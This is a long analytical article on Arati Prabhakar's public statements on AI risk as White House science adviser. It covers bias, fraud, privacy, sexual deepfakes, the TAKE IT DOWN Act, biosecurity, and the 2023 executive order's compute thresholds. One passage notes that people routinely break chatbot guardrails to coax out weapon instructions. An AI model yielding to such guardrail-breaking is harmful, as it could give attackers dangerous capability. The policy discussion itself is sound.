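# Arati Prabhakar on AI Risk: Present Harms and Frontier Dangers

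## Prabhakar's office and the AI debate of 2023 and 2024

Arati Prabhakar is an American engineer and applied physicist who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from October 2022 to January 2025. She was also President Joe Biden's chief adviser on science and technology, and she spent much of her first year on artificial intelligence. She spoke to Congress, reporters and conference audiences about an unusually wide range of AI dangers, from wrongful arrests after a faulty face match, biased mortgage decisions, fraud and lost jobs to AI-aided cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. She was less receptive to warnings that AI might kill everyone.

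### What the office could do

Prabhakar moved repeatedly between government and industry, according to her official White House biography. From 1993 she headed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. She then spent 15 years in Silicon Valley as a company executive and venture capitalist, and from 2012 to 2017 she ran DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It is unsurprising that a former head of NIST kept asking how to measure whether an AI system is safe, or that a former investor and DARPA director did not want the technology stopped.

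Prabhakar had less power at OSTP than those agencies had. In *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'* (2024), an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, she called her role "a staff job to the president first and foremost". The office had a tiny budget and about 140 people, nearly all on loan from other parts of government, nonprofits or universities. OSTP cannot fine a company, license a model or order another agency to drop a faulty system. Its staff advise the president, coordinate research across dozens of federal agencies, and develop policies that must be put into force by agencies under existing laws, by the president through executive orders, or by Congress through statutes. When Margonelli (2023), in *How does this country do big things?*, asked how an office without statutory power could lead on AI, Prabhakar answered that it had first made the White House pay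 attention, and that its continuing job was "technical ground truth", meaning a reliable account of what the technology can and cannot do.

A House hearing on 14 September 2023 showed the limits of OSTP's authority. Nancy Mace, the Republican in the chair, said that OSTP "is not a regulatory agency" (transcript published as House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2024). She asked why the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and operate, was more than two years late with guidance on their use of AI. Prabhakar could only answer, "We will get there." The law required OMB to coordinate with OSTP in drafting the guidance, but issuing it was OMB's job.

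### ChatGPT in the Oval Office

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after Prabhakar arrived. It is a chatbot built on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. In March 2023 she showed it to Biden in the Oval Office. By her account in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), they asked it about an obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case to a first grader, draft a legal brief and write a song. Biden went straight on to how people would use it, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. In early April the president took the subject up with a council of outside scientists and engineers that Prabhakar co-chaired. To the question whether AI was dangerous Biden replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be," according to Miller (2023), in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they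 must address…*

TIME suggests that Biden's later executive order on AI might not have happened without Prabhakar. That is hard to check, and the account of the demonstration comes from Prabhakar herself. Alondra Nelson, who led OSTP in the months before Prabhakar took over, gave Shivaram (2024) a less personal explanation, that the administration was under pressure after ChatGPT and moved fast. Biden's main actions on AI came within about six months, much faster than Washington's earlier responses to Big Tech. The demonstration probably sped up action that public alarm would have forced anyway.

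### Civil rights and extinction

By then, two different worries about AI were competing for Washington's attention. OSTP had published the main official statement of one of them, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022. That was Prabhakar's first week, so the work was her predecessors'; the Institute for Advanced Study's *How to Regulate AI* names Nelson as its architect. Under the Blueprint's five principles, people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation when an automated system is in use, and a human alternative. The typical case is a system already used to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a job application.

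The Blueprint was nonbinding. As Miller noted, it was a call to action without specific enforcement measures. Prabhakar defended it on 1 May 2023, calling it "a bedrock to stand on" while officials turned its ideas into practical policy, MeriTalk reported. At the September hearing, Representative Nick Langworthy raised the criticism that it conflicted with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. She replied that the Blueprint set out the values and the framework gave the first steps for acting on them.

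The other worry was about systems more powerful than any yet built. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* describes a March 2023 open letter in which thousands of people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked for a six-month halt to major AI projects. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, went further with a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement did not specify how AI would cause extinction or call for any particular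 law.

The two camps differed over evidence at least as much as over values. Investigators can count the applicants a biased lending model has refused, but the case for extinction risk depends on reasoning about machines that nobody has yet observed. Prabhakar did not fit neatly into either camp. She kept the Blueprint's values and took the danger of AI-aided biological and cyber attacks seriously, but gave little weight to extinction risk.

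### Company promises and an executive order

On 4 May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft came to the White House for a meeting that OSTP had initiated and Vice President Kamala Harris chaired. They included Altman and Amodei, who would sign the extinction sentence less than four weeks later. Harris told them that companies have an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products (Harris 2023, *Statement from Vice President Harris After Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the White House had taken a "useful step" that did not go far enough.

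That meeting led to a set of voluntary commitments, which Biden announced on 21 July with seven companies, the original four plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta. (Prabhakar told Margonelli it was late June, apparently a slip.) Eight more companies joined in September. Among other things, the firms promised to do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, and to watermark AI-generated content so people could recognize it. The commitments set no penalty for companies that broke them. In an Associated Press interview reprinted as Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks…* (2023), Prabhakar acknowledged that the realities of the market are "by definition, a constraint" on how far any company can go, and said that government had to meet its own responsibilities too.

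Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Prabhakar outlined it two weeks later in a speech at the Carnegie Endowment, which published the text in Cuéllar and Prabhakar's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023). Biden instructed NIST to develop ways to test whether AI models are safe and effective. The Labor Department was to write guidelines protecting workers, including those whose employers monitor them with AI. The order also covered labels for the government's own images and video, a hiring drive for AI specialists in federal agencies, a pilot program of shared computing and data for researchers, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and ways to keep the government aware of very large training runs.

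All of this rested on existing law, which let Biden act without waiting for Congress but also made the order easy to undo. Congress passed no broad AI statute in its place, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day Prabhakar's term ended.

### Bright sides, dark sides and the people who choose

Nearly everything Prabhakar said about AI rested on two ideas. The first was that people have always used powerful technologies for good and for ill, as she told the Milken Institute's conference on 1 May 2023. By September she was applying this idea to specific uses of AI. She wrote in *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (Prabhakar, 2023) that AI that writes code will produce better software and also faster cyberattacks. AI that designs biological molecules could speed up cancer treatments and could also make it easier to create a biological weapon. In the Carnegie speech,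 she added the example of a bank whose software processes applications quickly but builds discrimination into the decisions.

In each of these pairs, the same capability serves both the good use and the harmful one, so a government cannot simply ban the bad AI and keep the good. The pairs also explain why her list of risks, sorted into four categories in the testimony, is so long. If every use has a harmful counterpart, each new kind of use adds a risk to the list.

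In Prabhakar's view, the outcome depends on people. She said at Carnegie that those who work in AI talk about the "what" when the "who" is responsible, because people build the models, pick the training data, and decide what to connect a model to and what to automate. In *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (Hendrix, 2024), she said human choices were "the North Star for me" after years at DARPA and in Silicon Valley watching powerful technologies shape the world.

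This is a sound rule about blame, since it stops a company from blaming its software, but it is a less complete description of how AI goes wrong. A choice in the full sense requires some idea of what will follow, and Prabhakar told the Associated Press that deep-learning systems are "black box in nature". She said at the House hearing that nobody quite knows how to make AI systems safe and effective. A developer can therefore choose to release a model without choosing how it fails. She could answer that releasing a poorly tested model is itself a choice. That is true and fits her emphasis on testing, but it does not help with a system that passes its tests and misbehaves afterwards.

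The second idea is that government must manage the risks of AI in order to gain the benefits. In Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023), Prabhakar disputed the claim that regulation would make America lose its race with China. She compared regulation to the brakes on a car, which let a driver go faster. She also told TIME that consumers will not use a technology they do not trust.

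Her most developed comparison was with medicine. Before clinical trials, anyone could sell a powder that might cure or kill. She told Hendrix that trials are imperfect but show when a drug is safe and effective enough for a particular disease. AI needs something similar for each use, she said, because a model good enough to suggest ideas for poems may not be good enough to give medical advice.

The argument is strongest where the person at risk is also the customer, as with a patient taking a drug. It is weaker when a bank can profit from a lending model that treats refused applicants unfairly, or when a fraudster does not need the public to trust AI. The reason for rules in such cases is to prevent harm, whatever their effect on adoption. Regulation also helps only if it is well designed, a condition Prabhakar included but did not spell out.

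### Whose views they were

A science adviser in office speaks for the president. White House colleagues normally review prepared speeches and written testimony, so these are good evidence of what the administration would endorse and weaker evidence of what the speaker thinks. Live answers are less guarded, but they still come from an official the president can dismiss. When Mace asked Prabhakar what Biden had said to her about AI, she would not repeat what she had heard "in the Oval" and kept to the president's public remarks.

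Repetition helps distinguish the administration's lines from Prabhakar's own. The line that nobody wants to live in a world driven by technology that authoritarian regimes have shaped is the administration's, since it appears almost word for word in the September 2023 testimony, the Carnegie speech and the White House text of a June 2024 speech. The comparison with clinical trials is very likely her own, because she used it in an Associated Press interview in August 2023, with a medicine she takes every day as the example, before repeating it in the Carnegie speech three months later. The origin of the formula about managing risks to seize benefits is less clear. She called it "our North star" in May 2023 and later credited it to Biden and Harris, and she may well have helped write it for them.

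Her unscripted remarks do not necessarily reflect personal views, however. *White House tech policy director says every U.S. citizen must have the…* (Sternlicht, 2023) reported her saying on stage in December 2023 that citizens must be able to tell whether government images are authentic, which was already in the executive order. Her lack of interest in measuring AI against human intelligence is more likely to be a personal view. She expressed it in a podcast interview (Haddad, 2024, *Arati Prabhakar, Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*), and it does not appear in the testimony or the two prepared speeches. She had less reason for caution after the November 2024 election, but her university appearances, covered in *A vision for U.S. science success* (Dizikes, 2024) and *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (GW Today),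 ranged well beyond AI.

The main statements, in order:

| Date | Occasion | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Milken Institute Global Conference | Remarks on stage | MeriTalk |
| 10 July 2023 | Fortune Brainstorm Tech | Interview on stage | Fortune |
| August 2023 | Associated Press | Interview | Fortune |
| 14 September 2023 | House subcommittee | Written testimony | Prabhakar |
| 14 September 2023 | House subcommittee | Opening statement and answers under oath | House Committee on Oversight and Accountability |
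| Fall 2023 | *Issues in Science and Technology* | Interview | Margonelli |
| 14 November 2023 | Carnegie Endowment | Prepared speech | Cuéllar and Prabhakar |
| December 2023 | Fortune Brainstorm AI | Remarks on stage | Sternlicht |
| 12 June 2024 | Tech Policy Press podcast | Interview | Hendrix |
| 13 June 2024 | AI Aspirations conference | Prepared speech | White House |
| June 2024, published in July | Decoder podcast | Interview | *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'* |
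| 5 September 2024 | TIME list of influential people in AI | Profile with quotations | TIME |
| 23 October 2024 | Podcast with Tammy Haddad | Interview | Haddad |
| 20 November 2024 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Talk | Dizikes |
| 14 January 2025 | George Washington University | Public conversation | GW Today |

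## Harms already happening: fraud, bias, privacy and work

In her written testimony to the House subcommittee on 14 September 2023, Prabhakar sorted the dangers of AI into four categories: information integrity and fraud; safety and security; privacy, civil rights and civil liberties; and jobs and the economy. Safety and security covers dangers ranging from automated vehicle crashes to AI-aided cyber and biological attacks. The other three categories are largely harms people were already suffering in 2023.

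She had given a shorter list that March in a speech at the Summit for Democracy, published by the White House, which covered "reality distortion", the safety of physical, cyber and biological systems, bias, and privacy. She left out jobs, perhaps only because the ministers and ambassadors in the audience had come to talk about democracy. In a 2024 interview with Steven Levy of Wired, carried by Ben's Bites, she gave almost the same four categories as in the testimony. All three lists include fakes, security, discrimination and privacy, and she did not say in any of them which danger mattered most.

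### Bias learned from people

A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples rather than following rules that programmers write by hand. If those examples record human decisions, the system can pick up human prejudice. Prabhakar told the Associated Press, in the interview that Fortune reprinted, that systems trained on human data "sometimes distill the bias that's in that data".

In the March speech, Prabhakar cited a company whose AI system gave lower marks to résumés that mentioned women. She did not name the company, but the description fits Amazon. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) that the company had trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Without being programmed to prefer men, the models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word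 "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The report is good evidence that a model can learn bias from its training data, but weaker evidence that applicants were harmed. Amazon said its recruiters never evaluated candidates with the tool, while Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

In the September testimony she added that companies and organizations had used AI in ways that led to higher mortgage rates for Hispanic people. She cited no study. The best-known is *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a 2019 working paper by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace. It examines loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, guarantee against default. The guarantee fee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the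 value of the house. Two borrowers who match on both should therefore cost the lender the same, so any gap in their interest rates cannot reflect the lender's risk of default. Latino and Black borrowers, whom the study grouped together, paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a house and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $300,000 purchase loan, the larger gap comes to about $237 in the first year.

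The same paper found that algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders. In the version published in 2022, the algorithmic lenders' gap was similar to other lenders' on this type of loan and smaller on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. So the research supports a narrower claim than Prabhakar's, that automation did not remove an old disparity. It shows no sign that automation made the disparity worse. In her list of harms, Prabhakar never compares an AI system with the people it replaces, a comparison that matters a great deal to a policymaker deciding whether to restrict a lending model. She also gave no source for her companion claim that AI had produced less accurate medical diagnoses for Black people, and she did not say which systems she meant or how large the errors were.

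Police use of facial recognition can lead to wrongful arrests. The software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database of faces and returns the closest matches. A match is only a lead, and an innocent person can go to jail if the software picks a lookalike and officers treat the result as an identification. Prabhakar blamed inaccurate technology in March and systems "being used inappropriately" in August. At the University of Maryland in December 2024, she called such arrests "unbearable" and contrasted them with face scans at airport security, according to Maryland Today's *White House Science Policy Leader Cites Dangers, Opportunities at Presidential Forum*. Travelers volunteer for the airport scans, which serve one narrow purpose, and the operator deletes the images immediately. Police searches would still lack those features if the software were more accurate.

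### Combined data and cheap fakes

On privacy, Prabhakar told the Associated Press that each piece of data about a person "may not reveal much", but that the pieces together reveal a lot. A system that links a pharmacy purchase, a phone's location and a week of searches can infer an illness the person has told nobody about. AI makes it practical to link such data for the whole population. In the March speech she called data about people the most interesting in the world and therefore "the most dangerous". Her remedies at that stage were mostly technical, such as methods that let researchers analyze sensitive records without exposing individuals.

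She also connected privacy with misinformation in the Decoder interview. The AI that selects advertisements and social media posts works by learning more and more about each user, she said in *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'*. That AI was spreading bad information well before generative AI could produce it. A privacy law that limited what platforms may learn about users would therefore also slow the spread of falsehoods. This argument is plausible, though she did not estimate how much such a law would slow it.

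Generative AI has made falsehoods easier to produce. Prabhakar's testimony lists deceived individuals, manipulated financial markets and defrauded consumers, and mentions the elderly in particular. Once convincing fakes are common, people may also doubt real evidence, including authentic video in a courtroom. Watermarks on official images, which Sternlicht reported her describing as "one piece of a much broader set of actions", help people confirm that a government video is real. They do little for someone who gets a call in a cloned voice, since a swindler has no reason to label a fake.

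### Surveillance and replacement at work

Prabhakar told Hendrix that generative AI had put at risk creative jobs that people once thought computers could not do. She said technology can help workers do more and earn more but can also "hollow out jobs". She also objected that some employers use AI to watch their workers in ways that "even dehumanize jobs". Hendrix had raised the case of nurses, whose union feared that software would leave them checking boxes on a tablet instead of exercising judgment. Prabhakar answered that workers and unions must take part in decisions about how employers introduce the technology.

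The surveillance was already happening when Prabhakar spoke, but the replacement of workers was closer to a forecast, and the first large studies of it had conflicting results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used US payroll data and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark. Both studies cover AI that was much weaker than what employers can buy in late 2026.

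### Why sexual deepfakes were "a today problem"

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. Making one used to take editing software and some skill, but image generators removed the need for skill. Officials had spent a year asking which of generative AI's many possible harms would arrive first on a large scale, and by the spring of 2024 Prabhakar regarded sexual deepfakes as the answer. *The White House is pleading with Big Tech* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) quoted her on a "phenomenal acceleration" that mainly affected women and girls. She said teenage girls and gay children were already living with the problem.

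In the Decoder interview she used the example to argue against treating AI's worst effects as a future problem. "The machines don't have to make huge advances in capability for that to happen," she said. "That's a today problem." The damage depends on how many people can use a tool and how little it costs them, so a mediocre image generator open to everyone does more of this harm than an excellent one kept in a laboratory. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), Kolina Koltai, who studies AI abuse for the investigative group Bellingcat, said that early users had to install software on their own machines. Now anyone can upload a stranger's photograph to a website and get a convincing fake for a dollar or less.

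Prabhakar gave no count to show that the problem was accelerating, and with Hendrix she spoke more cautiously of "some evidence" of an alarming rise. Individual cases were easy to find. Fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, some of them made with a Microsoft design tool, and schools were dealing with pupils who made fake nudes of classmates. Federal prosecutors had charged a Wisconsin man with making thousands of sexual images of minors with Stable Diffusion, a model whose developer had released its components publicly. Prabhakar was right to say that the problem was not limited to either open-source or proprietary systems, since some of the Swift images came from a large company's own product.

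### From a call to action to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Nilay Patel, who hosts Decoder, asked her whether the restrictions should fall on the software maker, the chip maker or the operating system. Prabhakar replied that there was no single fix and that the way forward was to keep "shrinking the problem until you can choke it". She had already tried this a month earlier with Jennifer Klein, who directed the White House Gender Policy Council. *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Prabhakar and Klein, 2024), published on 23 May 2024, asked several industries for voluntary help. They asked payment companies to cut off sites whose main business was such abuse, and cloud providers and app stores to restrict tools marketed for undressing people without consent. They also asked makers of phone software to protect stored images better, and platforms to join services that help victims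 remove material.

Payment was the most promising of these points, because a site that cannot collect money has little reason to operate. Prabhakar said many payment firms already had terms that excluded this business but did not enforce them. The 19th (2024) reported that cutting off payments had been an effective way to spur action.

In September the White House (2024) announced the results. Cash App and Square were curbing payments to companies that produce or publish sexual abuse imagery. GitHub, the code-sharing site, had banned tools designed to make it. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models against producing such imagery and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", leaving each company to decide. The announcement included no new promise from Apple, which controls one of the two main app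 stores, or from the big card networks. It also included none from the sites that sell "nudify" services, whose business is making these images.

Congress made removal compulsory through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. First Lady Melania Trump was its best-known supporter. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces it, says it wrote to 15 large platforms and then to 12 nudify sites, warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. By September, it was directing victims to an official page for reporting platforms that missed the deadline, according to the FTC's *How to report a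 platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

The FTC's letters to the nudify sites show a gap in the law. The FTC objected that the companies gave victims no way to request removal, but not to the undressing tool itself, so a site might satisfy the complaint by adding a form and answering it promptly. Minnesota went further and banned the technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI then sued. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned nudify apps but thought the ban was so broad that it was "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

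Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act. The first person convicted under it, James Strahler of Ohio, had made more than 700 illicit images with dozens of AI platforms and over 100 web-based models. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years for crimes that also included cyberstalking and obscene depictions of children. Federal agents seized two domains that carried hundreds of thousands of fakes, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarizes a review by the newsletter Court Watch, which counted three successful prosecutions, all of men who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would reach more ordinary offenders, such as a former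 boyfriend or a classmate with one victim.

Victims still lack the federal right to sue that the DEFIANCE Act would give them. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but it has stalled in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.

### "Already illegal"

Prabhakar told Decoder that much of what worries people about AI is "already illegal". Fraud is a crime with or without AI. Employment and lending laws forbid discrimination by software as well as by people, so a company may use AI, she told Levy, "but it doesn't get you off the hook". In January 2025 she gave more examples, reported by GW Today: banks must explain why an algorithm turned down a loan application, and an FTC rule forbids using AI to impersonate a business or government agency. On this view, the law is mostly adequate but hard to enforce, because AI multiplies offenses faster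 than investigators can handle them.

Strahler's case illustrates the difficulty she describes. Police found him because one victim reported threatening messages, and they learned of the other victims only after searching his phone. Koltai said investigators often cannot tell which service an offender used without access to the offender's device, and that when one site closes, others replace it. Bias is even harder to police because rejected applicants seldom know that a model was involved, let alone how it treated other applicants.

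But her claim about the law was too sweeping. In June 2024, she included "this kind of online degradation" among the things already illegal. Federal law then banned sexual images of children, even fake ones, but had no specific crime of publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult, though some states did. The call to action she had signed a month earlier asked Congress to strengthen legal protections, and Congress later did so. In her 2023 testimony, she had been more cautious, saying that existing law covered "several" of the risks and that others required new legislation. Enforcement at scale has also led regulators back toward new rules. In September 2026, the FTC was considering an update to its impersonation rule to address advertising systems that may help scammers find victims, Newsroom America reported.

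Prabhakar recognized copyright as an exception. Developers train models on text, images and music that other people own, and she called this her best example of "new ground" because nobody had used intellectual property in quite this way before. Developers argue that training is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. She knew of no administration position on that and expected the courts to decide. Her own interest was in medicine, where drug companies hold clinical data that could train much better tools for designing drugs. Each company guards its own data, and she doubted they would pool it without an agreement on payment.

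### A list without priorities

Prabhakar thought the AI debate was a "cacophony" because everyone talks about the part they care about. The four categories are politically useful because they include each group's concern, which lets a civil rights lawyer, a union official and a biosecurity expert support the same policy. She also had a substantive reason for covering them all. She argued that AI matters because it enters so many activities, and that its risks will reach "different people over different timelines", so a government that picked one would miss the rest. She told Levy that the administration had deliberately made the 2023 executive order broad.

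The Republican Party attacked the order's breadth for different reasons. Its 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, saying it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Levy had raised a version of the second charge with Prabhakar, asking what right the government has to decide what counts as bias. She pointed to rules for the government's own use of AI and to existing discrimination laws. Her reply answers the charge that the government was inventing its own definition of bias, but it would not satisfy someone who dislikes how officials apply those laws. The order's breadth also meant that when Trump revoked it, its less controversial parts were lost with the rest. By contrast, he signed a narrow law on sexual deepfakes four months later.

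A more basic weakness is that an agency cannot use the list to decide how to divide its effort. An official with ten investigators and complaints about mortgage pricing, voice-cloning scams and worker surveillance would find all three on the list but no guidance on where to start. A usable ranking would need at least rough estimates, which Prabhakar did not supply, of how many people each harm affects, how badly, and how much of it the government could prevent.

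In practice she did set priorities, singling out sexual deepfakes because the harm was growing quickly and companies could act without waiting for Congress. Choosing priorities this way is sensible for a small office that cannot compel anyone, but it favors harms that already have visible victims and gives little weight to a rare disaster that has not yet happened.

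## Biological, cyber and national security dangers

Prabhakar also addressed rare disasters. The safety and security category in her September 2023 testimony includes automated vehicle crashes, battlefield errors, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and new biological threats. Prabhakar wrote that many of the risks at that time came from AI systems that were inaccurate or misapplied, whereas attacks would become easier as the technology improved. Better AI should therefore reduce crashes but make attackers more capable, so progress alone will not address all the risks in this category.

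She said little about the accidents. In the Carnegie speech she noted that AI meant to make cars safer can also lull drivers into "a dangerous complacency". That problem may grow as the software improves, because a driver who rarely has to intervene stops watching the road. She gave no example of a battlefield error, although she knew the subject well. *Her job* (Harvey, 2024) reports that under her leadership DARPA expanded a program to equip infantry with handheld drones and target-tracking munitions.

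### Less skill needed to attack

Many attacks never happen because most people who would like to do serious harm don't know how to break into a power grid's control system or work with a pathogen. Prabhakar's main claim was that AI can "lower the knowledge and skill required". In an Associated Press interview that Fortune reprinted, she said that people routinely break a chatbot's guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, and might coax it into explaining how to build a weapon.

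At Carnegie she went further and said that AI can help design biological threats "worse than what occurs in the natural world". A design tool mostly helps people who already have a laboratory and the training to use it, whereas a chatbot that explains known methods mostly helps beginners. A chatbot's refusals may slow beginners but don't stop experts, so the government would have to stop them at a later step, such as when they buy materials.

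She cited no study for either claim. Biden's 2023 executive order required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how far AI could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons (Federal Register, 2023). It also required the Pentagon to commission a National Academies study of the biological risks. The administration was acting on a plausible danger before it knew how large the danger was. That is defensible when the possible harm is this great, but her 2023 statements are therefore a forecast.

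### Authoritarian states and American leadership

In her testimony, Prabhakar also presented AI as a contest between states. She wrote that computation, data and algorithms are widely available, that China and Russia are investing heavily, and that authoritarian governments already use AI to censor and repress people. She concluded that American leadership in the world requires American leadership in AI. In a public conversation on 30 July 2024, transcribed in Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024), she called China's use of AI to control the lives of Uyghurs "really quite horrific". She complained to Hendrix that Congress had cut federal research spending the same week China announced a 10 percent increase.

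The country with the most advanced AI models is likely to see new dangers first and has more say over the rules that others adopt. As an example, Prabhakar cited the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States initiated and which, by her count, 122 other countries co-sponsored. But a lead does not stop a rival from acquiring the same capability a little later, and the rival probably will if the ingredients are as widely available as she said.

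Nilay Patel of Decoder put to Prabhakar the companies' argument that they must beat China and so should not have to think about safety rules. She replied that this was not really what she was hearing, since the industry spent a lot of time saying "Please do regulate us".

### Three sources of capability and risk

In the same interview, *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'*, Prabhakar said people had an oversimplified idea of where advances in AI come from. Most of the discussion was about training ever larger models on more data with more computing power. She added two other sources of new abilities, each of which also brings new risks. One is training on different kinds of data, such as biological measurements, sensor readings or government records about people. The other is building models into systems that take action, online or in the physical world, "like a self-driving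 car or a missile".

A biological design tool, a program that proposes new proteins as possible drugs, shows how the three differ:

- **More data and computing.** The developer trains the tool on more protein sequences with more computing power, and more of its proposals turn out to be molecules that work.
- **A new kind of data.** The developer adds records from clinical trials. The tool can now learn how a molecule behaves inside a patient, including whether it is toxic, which it could not have learned from the sequences alone. Knowledge of what harms the body helps people make safe drugs, and could also help someone with the opposite aim.
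- **A system that acts.** A laboratory connects the tool to software that orders materials and runs experiments. Previously a scientist read each proposal and decided whether to make it. Now a mistake or a malicious request could produce a real molecule before anyone has looked.

The last change does not alter the model itself, so a safety test of the model alone would give the same result before and after, even though the danger had grown.

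The reporting thresholds in the 2023 order depended on the type of training data as well as the amount of computation. A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also required reports on any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. A gap this large makes sense only if a modest biological model can be more dangerous than a much bigger model trained on ordinary text. The thresholds did not depend on what a developer connected a model to.

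The lower threshold fits a distinction Prabhakar drew at Brookings. She said faster drug design was possible "not because of large language models" but because of models trained on biological data, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold. The distinction also left a gap in the rule, because a general model, however good at biology, is not trained primarily on biological sequences and so faced only the threshold of 10^26 operations.

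The order required companies above a threshold to describe their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. They also had to hand over red-teaming results, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or find and exploit software flaws. In June 2024, seven months before the order ended, Patel asked what the government had learned from this. Prabhakar was not aware of any company that had reached the threshold yet.

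### Hundred-million-dollar models and hundred-dollar models

Prabhakar argued in November 2023 that powerful AI was spreading quickly because it was getting cheaper to build. Cuéllar and Prabhakar record her saying that when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that March, estimates of the training cost ranged from many tens of millions of dollars to more than $100 million. Better engineering and algorithms had reduced the computing and data that training required, though most people had expected later models to cost at least as much. MosaicML had spent $450,000 on a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost over $4 million. Meta and others had also published advanced models that anyone could adapt. People could tune a model to answer questions about Indian law or pass a US medical licensing exam for as little as $100.

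Prabhakar said people called the spread of AI democratization when they looked at the benefits and proliferation when they looked at the risks. "Both are true," she said, adding that policy had to start from the fact that AI was widely available.

Her figures are for developers who build on work that others have already paid for. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and anyone who tunes a model for $100 starts with one that a large company spent far more to train. Meanwhile, the cost of the most advanced models was rising. At Brookings, Prabhakar put the computing for the leading models in the billion-dollar range. A new capability is therefore expensive at first and cheap a few years later, which gives a government some time to prepare defenses while only a few companies have the capability.

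Better algorithms also weaken a compute threshold, because a developer can use them to build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. The order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, but the department would have had to lower them to keep covering models of the same capability, and lower thresholds would have covered many more developers.

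### Why a model is harder to control than uranium

Patel asked whether, since anyone can download an open-source model, the government would have to restrict what a computer can run. Prabhakar replied that he meant regulating models, while she meant regulating how people use them. She doubted that regulating models would work, saying that a model is "a collection of weights" and "it's not like controlling nuclear materials". A file of weights costs almost nothing to copy and can be sent across a border undetected, whereas bomb-grade uranium is scarce, hard to make and possible to detect.

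She also thought that control would have a drawback even if it worked, since restricting biological design tools might slow the search for breakthrough drugs. She told Harvey that she starts by treating any powerful technology as "value-neutral", because only people have values. This implies that the law should look at what a person does with a model.

This approach suits fraud or discrimination, where cases are common and penalties can deter others. It works much less well for an engineered pandemic. The law already forbids biological attacks, but prosecuting an attacker afterwards would not undo the deaths, and someone willing to cause them may not fear prison. To prevent such harms, a government has to act earlier, on the AI model, the materials needed for an attack, or both.

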